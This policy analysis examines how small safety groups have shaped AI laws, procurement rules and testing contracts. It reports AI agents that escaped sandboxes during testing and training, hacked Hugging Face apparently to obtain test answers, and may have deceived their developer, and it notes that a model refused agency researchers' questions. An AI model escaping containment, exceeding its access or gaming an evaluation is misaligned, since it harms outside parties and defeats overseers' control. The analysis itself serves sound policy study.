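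In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July.

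Loss of control over AI is one of the main dangers SB 53's sponsors had in mind. But Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine clause by clause in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the minimum ranges from an injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

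Arnold and Llerena think the attack may have met the first two conditions of the fourth category. The models may have deceived OpenAI, and OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape. They are more doubtful about the third condition, because the attack caused little financial damage and injured nobody. They also object that the state often needs a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but the developer has to report only if it did. Even a required report needs to include little more than the date and a short summary.

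The sponsors' September 2025 concessions may have created part of this gap. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, those amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", so an earlier text might have covered the attack, though it is hard to be sure. Wiener blames the choice of bill and thinks Newsom should have accepted the original, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That bill counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have made much the same argument about that clause.

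The public learned about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. METR, a small nonprofit that tests frontier models, later published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR influenced the debate by producing evidence, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation, which SB 53 does not require.

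In August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it wanted companies to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposal came soon after OpenAI's own accident, so the accident is a better explanation for its change of mind than eight months under the law.

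### California sues under an older law

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the attack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. He sued the company on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). Bonta also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

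None of the claims reported so far rests on SB 53, so Bonta could have brought them even if it had never passed. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support a case under the Unfair Competition Law, because that law covers unlawful practices.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The older laws also let Bonta seek remedies that SB 53 does not provide for a developer's breaches. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. For a company as large as OpenAI, a court order about how it tests models could matter far more than a $1 million fine.

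The investigation also seems to have obtained information that the public didn't have. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its AI agents, but had publicly reported only 27 of them. OpenAI might have told the Office of Emergency Services about some of the others in confidence. The incidents varied widely in severity and were not all successful attacks. Some involved agents that only went online during a test.

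OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. No court has yet tested the state's allegations or issued a ruling under SB 53.

SB 53 could still help in cases like this one. Bonta argues in part that OpenAI's statements about safety misled the public, and SB 53 requires companies to publish more such statements in more detail. A prosecutor can compare a company's published framework with its internal records. This would indirectly benefit the sponsors, who presented the law as a way to hold companies to their word.

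### Companies can rewrite their frameworks

SB 53 does little to constrain a company that announces a change to its framework, as Anthropic showed early on. On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which served as its frontier framework. The old version promised to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

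The company would have risked a fine by secretly breaking the promise, but SB 53 lets companies delete such promises openly. Either way, the company can train the same model with the same safeguards, so the law does more to stop companies from misleading the public than to protect the public from the model.

A promise to pause is useful mainly because it holds when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic's revision removed the promise for exactly those circumstances. Anthropic can still reasonably say that the revision was more than a retreat, since the new policy added regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety. A pause by one company also achieves less if its rivals use the time to overtake it.

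Anthropic supported SB 53 partly as protection against competitive pressure to cut back on safety, but it seems to have given in to that pressure after the law took effect. The law sets no minimum standard for a framework, so a company that kept a demanding promise was still at a disadvantage.

Enforcement could even encourage weaker promises if companies can be fined for breaking precise commitments but not for publishing vague ones. Nothing suggests that this was Anthropic's reason, and a $1 million fine is probably too small to matter much. A larger fine would give companies more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to make fewer of them unless the law also set minimum standards.

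Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company must report only what its assessments find, and no rule says how thorough they must be, it has an incentive to look less carefully.

### Europe has stronger powers

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

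The Commission sent information requests to companies that same month. A request does not accuse a company of wrongdoing, but it is harder to ignore than a nonprofit's open letter because the Commission can fine a company for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer. The requests show that the Commission has begun to use its powers, but not that any company has changed a model in response.

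The Code of Practice also gives the regulator more information than SB 53 does. Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter must send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, much of which the public never sees. A signatory can still revise its framework, but it must keep assessing all four of the Code's compulsory risks, such as loss of control. Most signatories already tested for several of these risks, so the Code's main effect is probably to make that testing harder to abandon.

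Europe's system also has gaps. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies also keep their most capable models in-house for months before anyone in Europe can buy them, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. What the AI Office learns could help other governments, because the Act lets the EU share confidential information with non-EU countries under an agreement. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States get information this way.

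### Other states copied the law and its weaknesses

A small organization's influence grows if other governments copy a law it helped to write. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, finds that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. (Its lead writer was Scott Singer, so, like his earlier assessment of the law, it partly judges his own approach.)

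New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and Encode and Tech Oversight campaigned for it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as California's SB 1047 would have. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

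Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than SB 53's, and decided to set up an office to oversee the developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it cannot explain anything that companies did in 2026.

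Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, which will require independent audits every year from 2028. California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 53. The Illinois audits may therefore do more to change how companies behave than anything else that followed from the California law. If an auditor finds that a company ignores its framework in one state, that finding matters in every state. If a small group proposed the audit clause and no one else would have, its work in Illinois could matter more than its work in California.

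Connecticut copied only one part of the approach. In May, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law that includes protections for whistleblowers who work on frontier models (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

When states copy a law, they also copy its mistakes. Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore not have to be reported in any of the three states. If the sponsors of SB 53 deserve some credit for the laws that followed it, they also share responsibility for a concession that other states repeated.

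### What made companies more careful in 2026?

In August, OpenAI warned that an upcoming model called Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, Fortune (2026) reported. For two weeks, it also paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organizations during tests, stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

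These pauses delayed the companies while they were competing for customers, so they are better evidence of caution than a new document would be. But SB 53 does not require a company to pause training, and it had been in force for seven months before the pauses began. Their timing fits the security incidents much more closely.

EU enforcement began on 2 August, within weeks of the incidents, which makes it a more serious alternative explanation. But the companies had known the date for two years, so it would explain gradual preparation better than a sudden halt. The same European rules also applied to all the large developers, while OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after their own models had broken out.

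Another incident, on 20 September, supports the same conclusion. According to California's complaint as reported by IBTimes UK, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person stopped it. OpenAI then announced a pause in all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

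The White House accord came too late to have caused any of these pauses. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". It could influence what they do next, but it has no legal penalties. On 4 September, Wiener, Bores and Illinois representative Daniel Didech had called for an industry safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), but there is no evidence that their appeal led to the accord.

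The laws may have contributed to the pauses less directly. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under a framework that SB 53 now requires it to follow, and ignoring that framework would have exposed it to a fine and to complaints like the Midas Project's. But OpenAI would probably have paused even without SB 53, because it had written the framework years before the law, and a $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

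The sponsors' stronger case rests on what governments did after the incidents. California already had an office that received AI incident reports and a statute that legislators could amend, so within weeks OpenAI and others had something specific to argue about. CBS News reports that Newsom then signed two more bills to strengthen AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape human control. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement.

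## Can government purchasing multiply a small organization's influence?

Governments can influence AI companies as customers as well as regulators. An agency can set conditions on the AI it buys, and companies may then apply the same conditions to the products they sell to other customers. Agencies can also hire small organizations to test models.

So far, small safety groups have gained more from testing contracts than from shaping purchase conditions. Several of these groups are helping the EU measure the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The technology industry had more influence than safety groups on the main American purchase conditions, which contain little about catastrophes. Government buying power can also work against safety, as when the Pentagon shut out Anthropic for limiting military uses of its model.

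### When a purchase condition spreads

A purchase condition binds a company only in its dealings with that buyer. A small organization that gets one adopted therefore gains much more if the company treats all its customers the same way. Whether that happens depends largely on cost:

cost of accepting the condition = C + min(S, A)

- C is the cost of meeting the condition for the government.
- S is the cost of keeping a separate version for the government.
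- A is the extra cost of applying the condition to all other customers.

The company accepts the contract if it expects to earn more than this total, and the condition spreads if A is smaller than S. As an invented example, suppose a contract would bring in $40 million before these costs, C is $5 million and S is $10 million. If A is $3 million, the company applies the condition to everyone and pays $8 million. If A is $60 million, it keeps a separate government version and pays $15 million. If A stays at $60 million but S rises to $50 million, even the cheaper way to comply costs $55 million, so the company turns the contract down.

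As with EU rules, conditions on the model itself spread most easily to a company's other customers. A rule about where to store government data will hardly spread, because the company can store that data separately.

Purchasing conditions also influence a company only if it wants to keep the government as a customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The five biggest spenders on AI infrastructure together spend that much in about two hours, so a large company could afford to lose such a contract. But a condition has more influence if it also binds the government's other suppliers, because a software company that builds on another company's model must then ask that company to meet the same terms.

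### The federal AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other federal agencies buy goods and services. In March 2026 it released a draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for its AI contracts.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would let agencies use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The AI could not refuse requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies, although the vendor would not have to retrain its model. GSA wanted vendors to have less say over how the government used their AI, whereas in 2023 the Future of Life Institute had asked the EU to make developers cut off customers who misused their models.

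GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA postponed the AI clause and extended the first comment period to 3 April. GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August, according to Ramsden and Loring (2026). The final version came out on 28 September and took effect on 19 October.

The table compares the March draft with the final clause, based on descriptions in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

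| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Testing | The government may run its own benchmarks at any time | The government may run automated tests, including for safety |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours if government data may be affected |
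| Weaker safeguards | Tell the government within seven days | Tell the government within seven days |
| Use rights | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals under vendor policy | A license to use the model |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Use American systems as much as possible |
| Political neutrality | AI must be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |

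Both versions of the clause override a vendor's own terms where the two conflict. The scope of the license therefore determines how far a vendor can still limit the government's uses.

The right to test for safety and the seven-day warning are the most useful parts of the clause for a group worried about catastrophic risk. A vendor that must report weaker safeguards has to check for them after each update, and it could tell its other customers what it finds with little extra effort. But the clause doesn't set a minimum safety standard, and an agency can buy a model without testing it.

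The incident rule mainly protects government data. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models probably would not have triggered it, because the models were in an internal test and broke into a private company's systems.

Another rule might discourage companies from bringing European safety measures into American products. MeriTalk reports that contractors must disclose whether they changed a model to comply with a foreign government's requirements, which would seem to include the EU's AI Act. A vendor that discloses such a change can still win the contract, but if it fears that officials will view the change unfavorably, it has a reason to keep a separate version for Europe.

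The clause took effect in October, too recently to judge whether vendors will extend any of it to other customers. It is also easier to undo than a statute, because GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to its own purchasing rules that it can rescind. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comments.

### Whose requests GSA adopted

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft objected to how the draft treated models built by other companies or open-source projects. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, said it could not take responsibility for systems it did not control. Nvidia warned that the draft would exclude open models, because their publishers might have no relationship with the government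 and could not meet the terms.

Companies got several changes of the kind they had asked for:

- The clause no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only for its own internal work.
- Subcontractors have duties only if they handle government data. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".
- Contractors don't have to pass rules on foreign control down to fully open models, though models that publish only their weights get no such exception.
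- If the government cancels a contract because the vendor broke the rules, the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system is limited to 25 percent of the affected order.
- Vendors can reuse some existing federal cybersecurity reports instead of writing new ones.

Robles (2026) notes in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final clause includes changes industry groups had requested, which fits the American research on agency rules. But the clause still overrides vendors' commercial terms, and Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

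Nonprofits had some success as well. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology criticized the June draft's "unbiased AI principles" in a joint letter. An executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow these principles, which include a ban on favoring ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. GSA cut most of this language. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the revised version offered fewer openings for "political weaponization" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

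But companies disliked those principles too. An association of government contractors had told GSA that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality. Baumgartner and colleagues found that rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, and because that happened here, it is hard to say how much the nonprofits added. All four nonprofits also work on civil liberties, privacy or technology policy more broadly. None of the main changes made the clause stricter about catastrophic risk, so they are not evidence that an AI safety group influenced it.

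The best evidence of one person's influence concerns a definition. Jessica Tillipman, who specializes in government procurement law at George Washington University, spoke at GSA's public listening session in July. She proposed three questions for deciding whether information about how the government uses AI needs protection:

- Does it exist because the government used the AI?
- Does it reveal how the government operates?
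- Can someone draw that conclusion from many records together, even if no single record reveals it?

The last question matters because one log entry may look harmless while a month of entries shows that an agency is preparing an operation.

The final clause defines "Government Usage Context" in almost the same way. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the term covers a record, or several records together, that exists because the government used the model and that either reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities.

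The March draft already mentioned "government usage context" but left it undefined. Tillipman apparently supplied a test for the term, which GSA had struggled to define, although other commenters may have suggested something similar. Her success shows that a person without a lobbying budget can influence the text of a federal purchasing rule. It probably helped that her definition also suited vendors, who wanted to know which data they could keep.

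States and cities buy AI too, and a small group might find it easier to get a hearing from a city's purchasing office than from GSA. But a city is a less valuable customer, so its conditions would probably spread only if many other buyers copied them. The federal clause does not show whether small groups have already shaped such rules.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that government purchasing can also pressure a company to drop its safety limits. According to a court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

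In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration calls the Department of War, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February, he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Hegseth then declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, a label that lets the Pentagon go beyond ending its own purchases and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Three days later, the department ordered those products removed from its own systems within 180 days.

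The administration also told other federal agencies to stop using Claude. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that GSA ended an agreement that had made Claude available across all three branches of government. GSA released its draft clause, which includes a license for any lawful purpose, on the same day as the Pentagon's removal order.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the first law and issued a permanent injunction. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about the use of AI.

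The government won under the other law. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The courts reached different results partly because the laws define the risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The majority in Washington held that the government did not have to show bad intent, but Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought it did.

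The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate mid-operation.

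That is a reasonable worry for a military customer, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide which lawful operations go ahead. But the Pentagon could have solved much of the problem by using another model for its operations, without declaring Anthropic a risk to its whole supply chain. The majority, however, accepted the department's view that no milder measure would have worked.

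The ruling could affect safety measures well beyond this contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. On that reasoning, training a model to refuse certain requests might make it a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

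Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch.

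The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to accept its term, but it made refusal expensive, and other vendors now know what a similar ban could cost them. A nonprofit that asks companies to forbid dangerous uses of AI should expect some of them to worry about losing government work.

The government version of Claude also gives reason to doubt that purchase conditions will spread to a company's other products. A company that already maintains a separate version for the government may be able to confine a condition to that version at little extra cost. Confining conditions this way limits both the harm when a government demands fewer safeguards and the benefit when it demands more.

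### Hiring small organizations to test AI

Safety groups can have a more direct role when a government hires them. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total value at €9,080,000. The work came in six parts, or lots:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
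2. cyberattacks
3. loss of control over AI
4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks
6. software and infrastructure for testing AI agents

The subjects of Lots 1 to 4 match the four risks that the Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess in every case.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization founded in 2022, leads the consortium that won Lot 1. The consortium also includes SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, a Paris organization that works on AI governance and risk modeling. Its subcontractors are the Centre for the Governance of AI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for Lot 4, where it will try to get models to manipulate people. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) does not name the lead contractor on Lot 4 or the winners of the remaining lots.

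The money is modest. If the Commission had divided it equally among the lots, Lot 1 would be worth about €1.5 million over three years, or roughly €500,000 a year shared by six organizations. But because the client pays for the work, it costs the groups' donors little. That makes B smaller in the formula for net leverage, so even a slight influence on the EU's decisions could be good value.

SecureBio (2026) describes the European contract as its second major one for biological evaluations, after an award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It does not give the value of the American award.

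In October 2025, SaferAI won a £63,542.92 contract to review how the UK's AI Security Institute assesses risk. The award notice, DSIT's *Justification* (2025), lists the buyer as DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, which handles purchasing for Britain's energy and science departments.

The British notice contains rare evidence about whether another organization could have replaced SaferAI. The government awarded the contract without a competition, on the ground that, for technical reasons, only one supplier could do the work. But the notice gives no details, and making this claim also spares a buyer the trouble of running a competition.

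FAR.AI's consortium is easier to replace, since the Commission held an open tender and would probably have hired someone else if the consortium hadn't bid. The replacement might have been a consulting firm with more experience in public tenders than in biological threats. In that case, the consortium's effect is the difference between its tests and the ones that firm would have produced.

### What testers can influence

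According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the contractors on the five risk lots will run tests and also help decide what to test and how much risk is too much.

A risk model describes step by step how an attack or accident could happen. For a biological attack, the contractors might look for steps where most would-be attackers fail today. They would then test how much an AI model helps with those steps and propose a threshold above which that help becomes a serious risk.

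These choices can decide whether a model looks safe or dangerous. The contractors will test whether a model can supply written knowledge if they think a lack of it is the main obstacle, or how well the model helps someone solve problems in the lab if they think practical laboratory skill matters more.

SecureBio's job includes measuring how well human experts do on its tests, which lets the AI Office compare AI models' scores with the experts' scores. Contractors may also run uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI.

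Under the notice, some new tests will be "private to the Commission". Companies cannot easily train a model to pass a test they have never seen. But outside scientists cannot check a secret test for mistakes, so the Commission has to trust its contractors more.

The contractors will also write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments, and brief the Commission regularly on new models and incidents. As a contractor, a small organization writes the first draft instead of asking someone else to change one, as those commenting on the Code of Practice had to. Busy officials may keep much of what the contractor writes.

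Some of the same people have now worked on both the rules and the testing. Markus Anderljung, who was a vice-chair for the Code, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which will help with threat modeling under the contract. Having both roles gives the organization more influence than either would alone. But companies could complain that a small circle of like-minded people writes the rules and then judges whether models are safe.

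The Commission, not its contractors, decides whether to demand changes to a model or restrict its sale. It may reject a threshold that a contractor proposes, or accept one and still do nothing when a model crosses it. France and Germany opposed strict rules in 2023 partly to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and a government could make a similar case against acting on a worrying test result.

In the United States, testing contracts and purchase conditions could reinforce each other. CAISI is helping GSA select benchmarks and test models before agencies use them, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Since CAISI has hired SecureBio, a small organization's evaluation could in principle become part of a federal purchasing decision. GSA's clause allows such tests, but vendors would have little reason to change anything unless agencies refused to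 buy models that failed them.

### Can a contractor criticize its client?

A group that depends on a government contract may hesitate to criticize that government, even if no official asks it to soften a finding. It may want another contract when the current one ends, and it could lose access to confidential information if officials stop trusting it.

SaferAI's British contract shows how government work could discourage a small organization from criticizing its client. A government purchasing office paid SaferAI to review the methods of the government's own AI institute. A harsh review might have been the most useful one, but SaferAI may also have wanted more work from the same client. The contract was probably too small to create much dependence. A three-year European contract could pay several salaries, so losing it would do more damage.

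Groups that campaign for stricter rules face a further problem. A contractor might think the Commission is ignoring a dangerous model, but the staff who know most about the danger may have learned of it while running private tests. They might then be unable to publish their evidence, and the organization could lose its most persuasive public argument.

Government money still has an advantage over money from AI companies, because a company wants its model to look safe, while a regulator usually has less reason to prefer one result. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act, so an evaluator that works for it doesn't need to stay on good terms with the company whose model it tests.

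Having several clients reduces the risk. SecureBio has worked for both the American government and the EU, so losing one might hurt it less than losing an only client would. Illinois's compulsory audits, which begin in 2028, could give testers another source of income, although the audited companies might pay for them. Donations may protect a group's independence better, provided the donors have no stake in the results.

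## What political backlash has followed?

Campaigns for AI laws have been followed by subpoenas, attempts in Washington to override state laws, and tens of millions of dollars in election spending. By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any of the state laws on frontier AI. The link to advocacy is clearest in the campaign against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Advocacy was only one of several causes of the federal push to override state laws, and OpenAI's subpoenas had more to do with a lawsuit over the company's structure.

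### Subpoenas and a senator's letter

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Calvin made this public in October. OpenAI wanted, among other things, Encode's communications about SB 53. It also subpoenaed several other nonprofits, including the Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of violating SB 53.

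OpenAI said it needed the information for its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Musk was trying to stop the company from restructuring its for-profit business, and Encode had filed a brief supporting him. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was behind them. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode.

The lawsuit explains OpenAI's choice of targets fairly well, because some of the groups had criticized the restructuring but had little to do with SB 53. It doesn't explain the questions about SB 53 well, since Encode's messages about a state bill would reveal little about Musk's money. Those questions may have been routine, because lawyers often ask for more than they need. More likely, Encode's work on the bill led OpenAI to broaden the subpoena but wasn't the reason OpenAI sent it.

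The subpoenas didn't stop the groups. Newsom signed SB 53 the month after the deputy's visit, Encode kept campaigning, and the Midas Project brought its complaint against OpenAI early in 2026. But sending a subpoena costs a large company almost nothing, while a nonprofit with a few staff has to find a lawyer and search its messages to respond. Other groups may have decided to avoid opposing OpenAI without anyone knowing.

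In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about foreign influence on American AI policy and asked whether organizations involved in it should have registered as foreign agents. He named the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit whose researcher Markus Anderljung was then helping to draft the EU's Code of Practice.

The Centre had not sponsored either California bill, so a small organization can attract this kind of attention through research and advice alone. The Centre has continued to work for governments since the letter and is now a subcontractor on the European Commission's testing contract. The accusation could do more harm in the United States, where a legislator may not want to be seen taking advice from a group that a senator has called a foreign influence.

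### Overriding the states

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years through a clause in a budget bill. Cruz led the effort, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which summarizes a Politico investigation, reports that the large technology companies had used their influence with the Trump administration to promote the clause. The House passed the moratorium, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

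President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. It also made states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued against each of the administration's moves that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Those moves include a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026. Under it, federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

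Lawsuits can lead a state to weaken a law even without a ruling, though. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act, which mainly dealt with discrimination by AI systems. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already postponed the original act in 2025, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change that was already under way.

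Small safety groups can't have been the main cause of the backlash. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of the bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the moratorium's backers started their campaign months before SB 53 passed. Companies that disliked dealing with 50 legislatures would have wanted a federal law even if Encode had never existed.

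The groups' influence is easier to see in the details of later legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill was evidently a response to state action on frontier models, which small sponsors had helped start.

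### The case for one national standard

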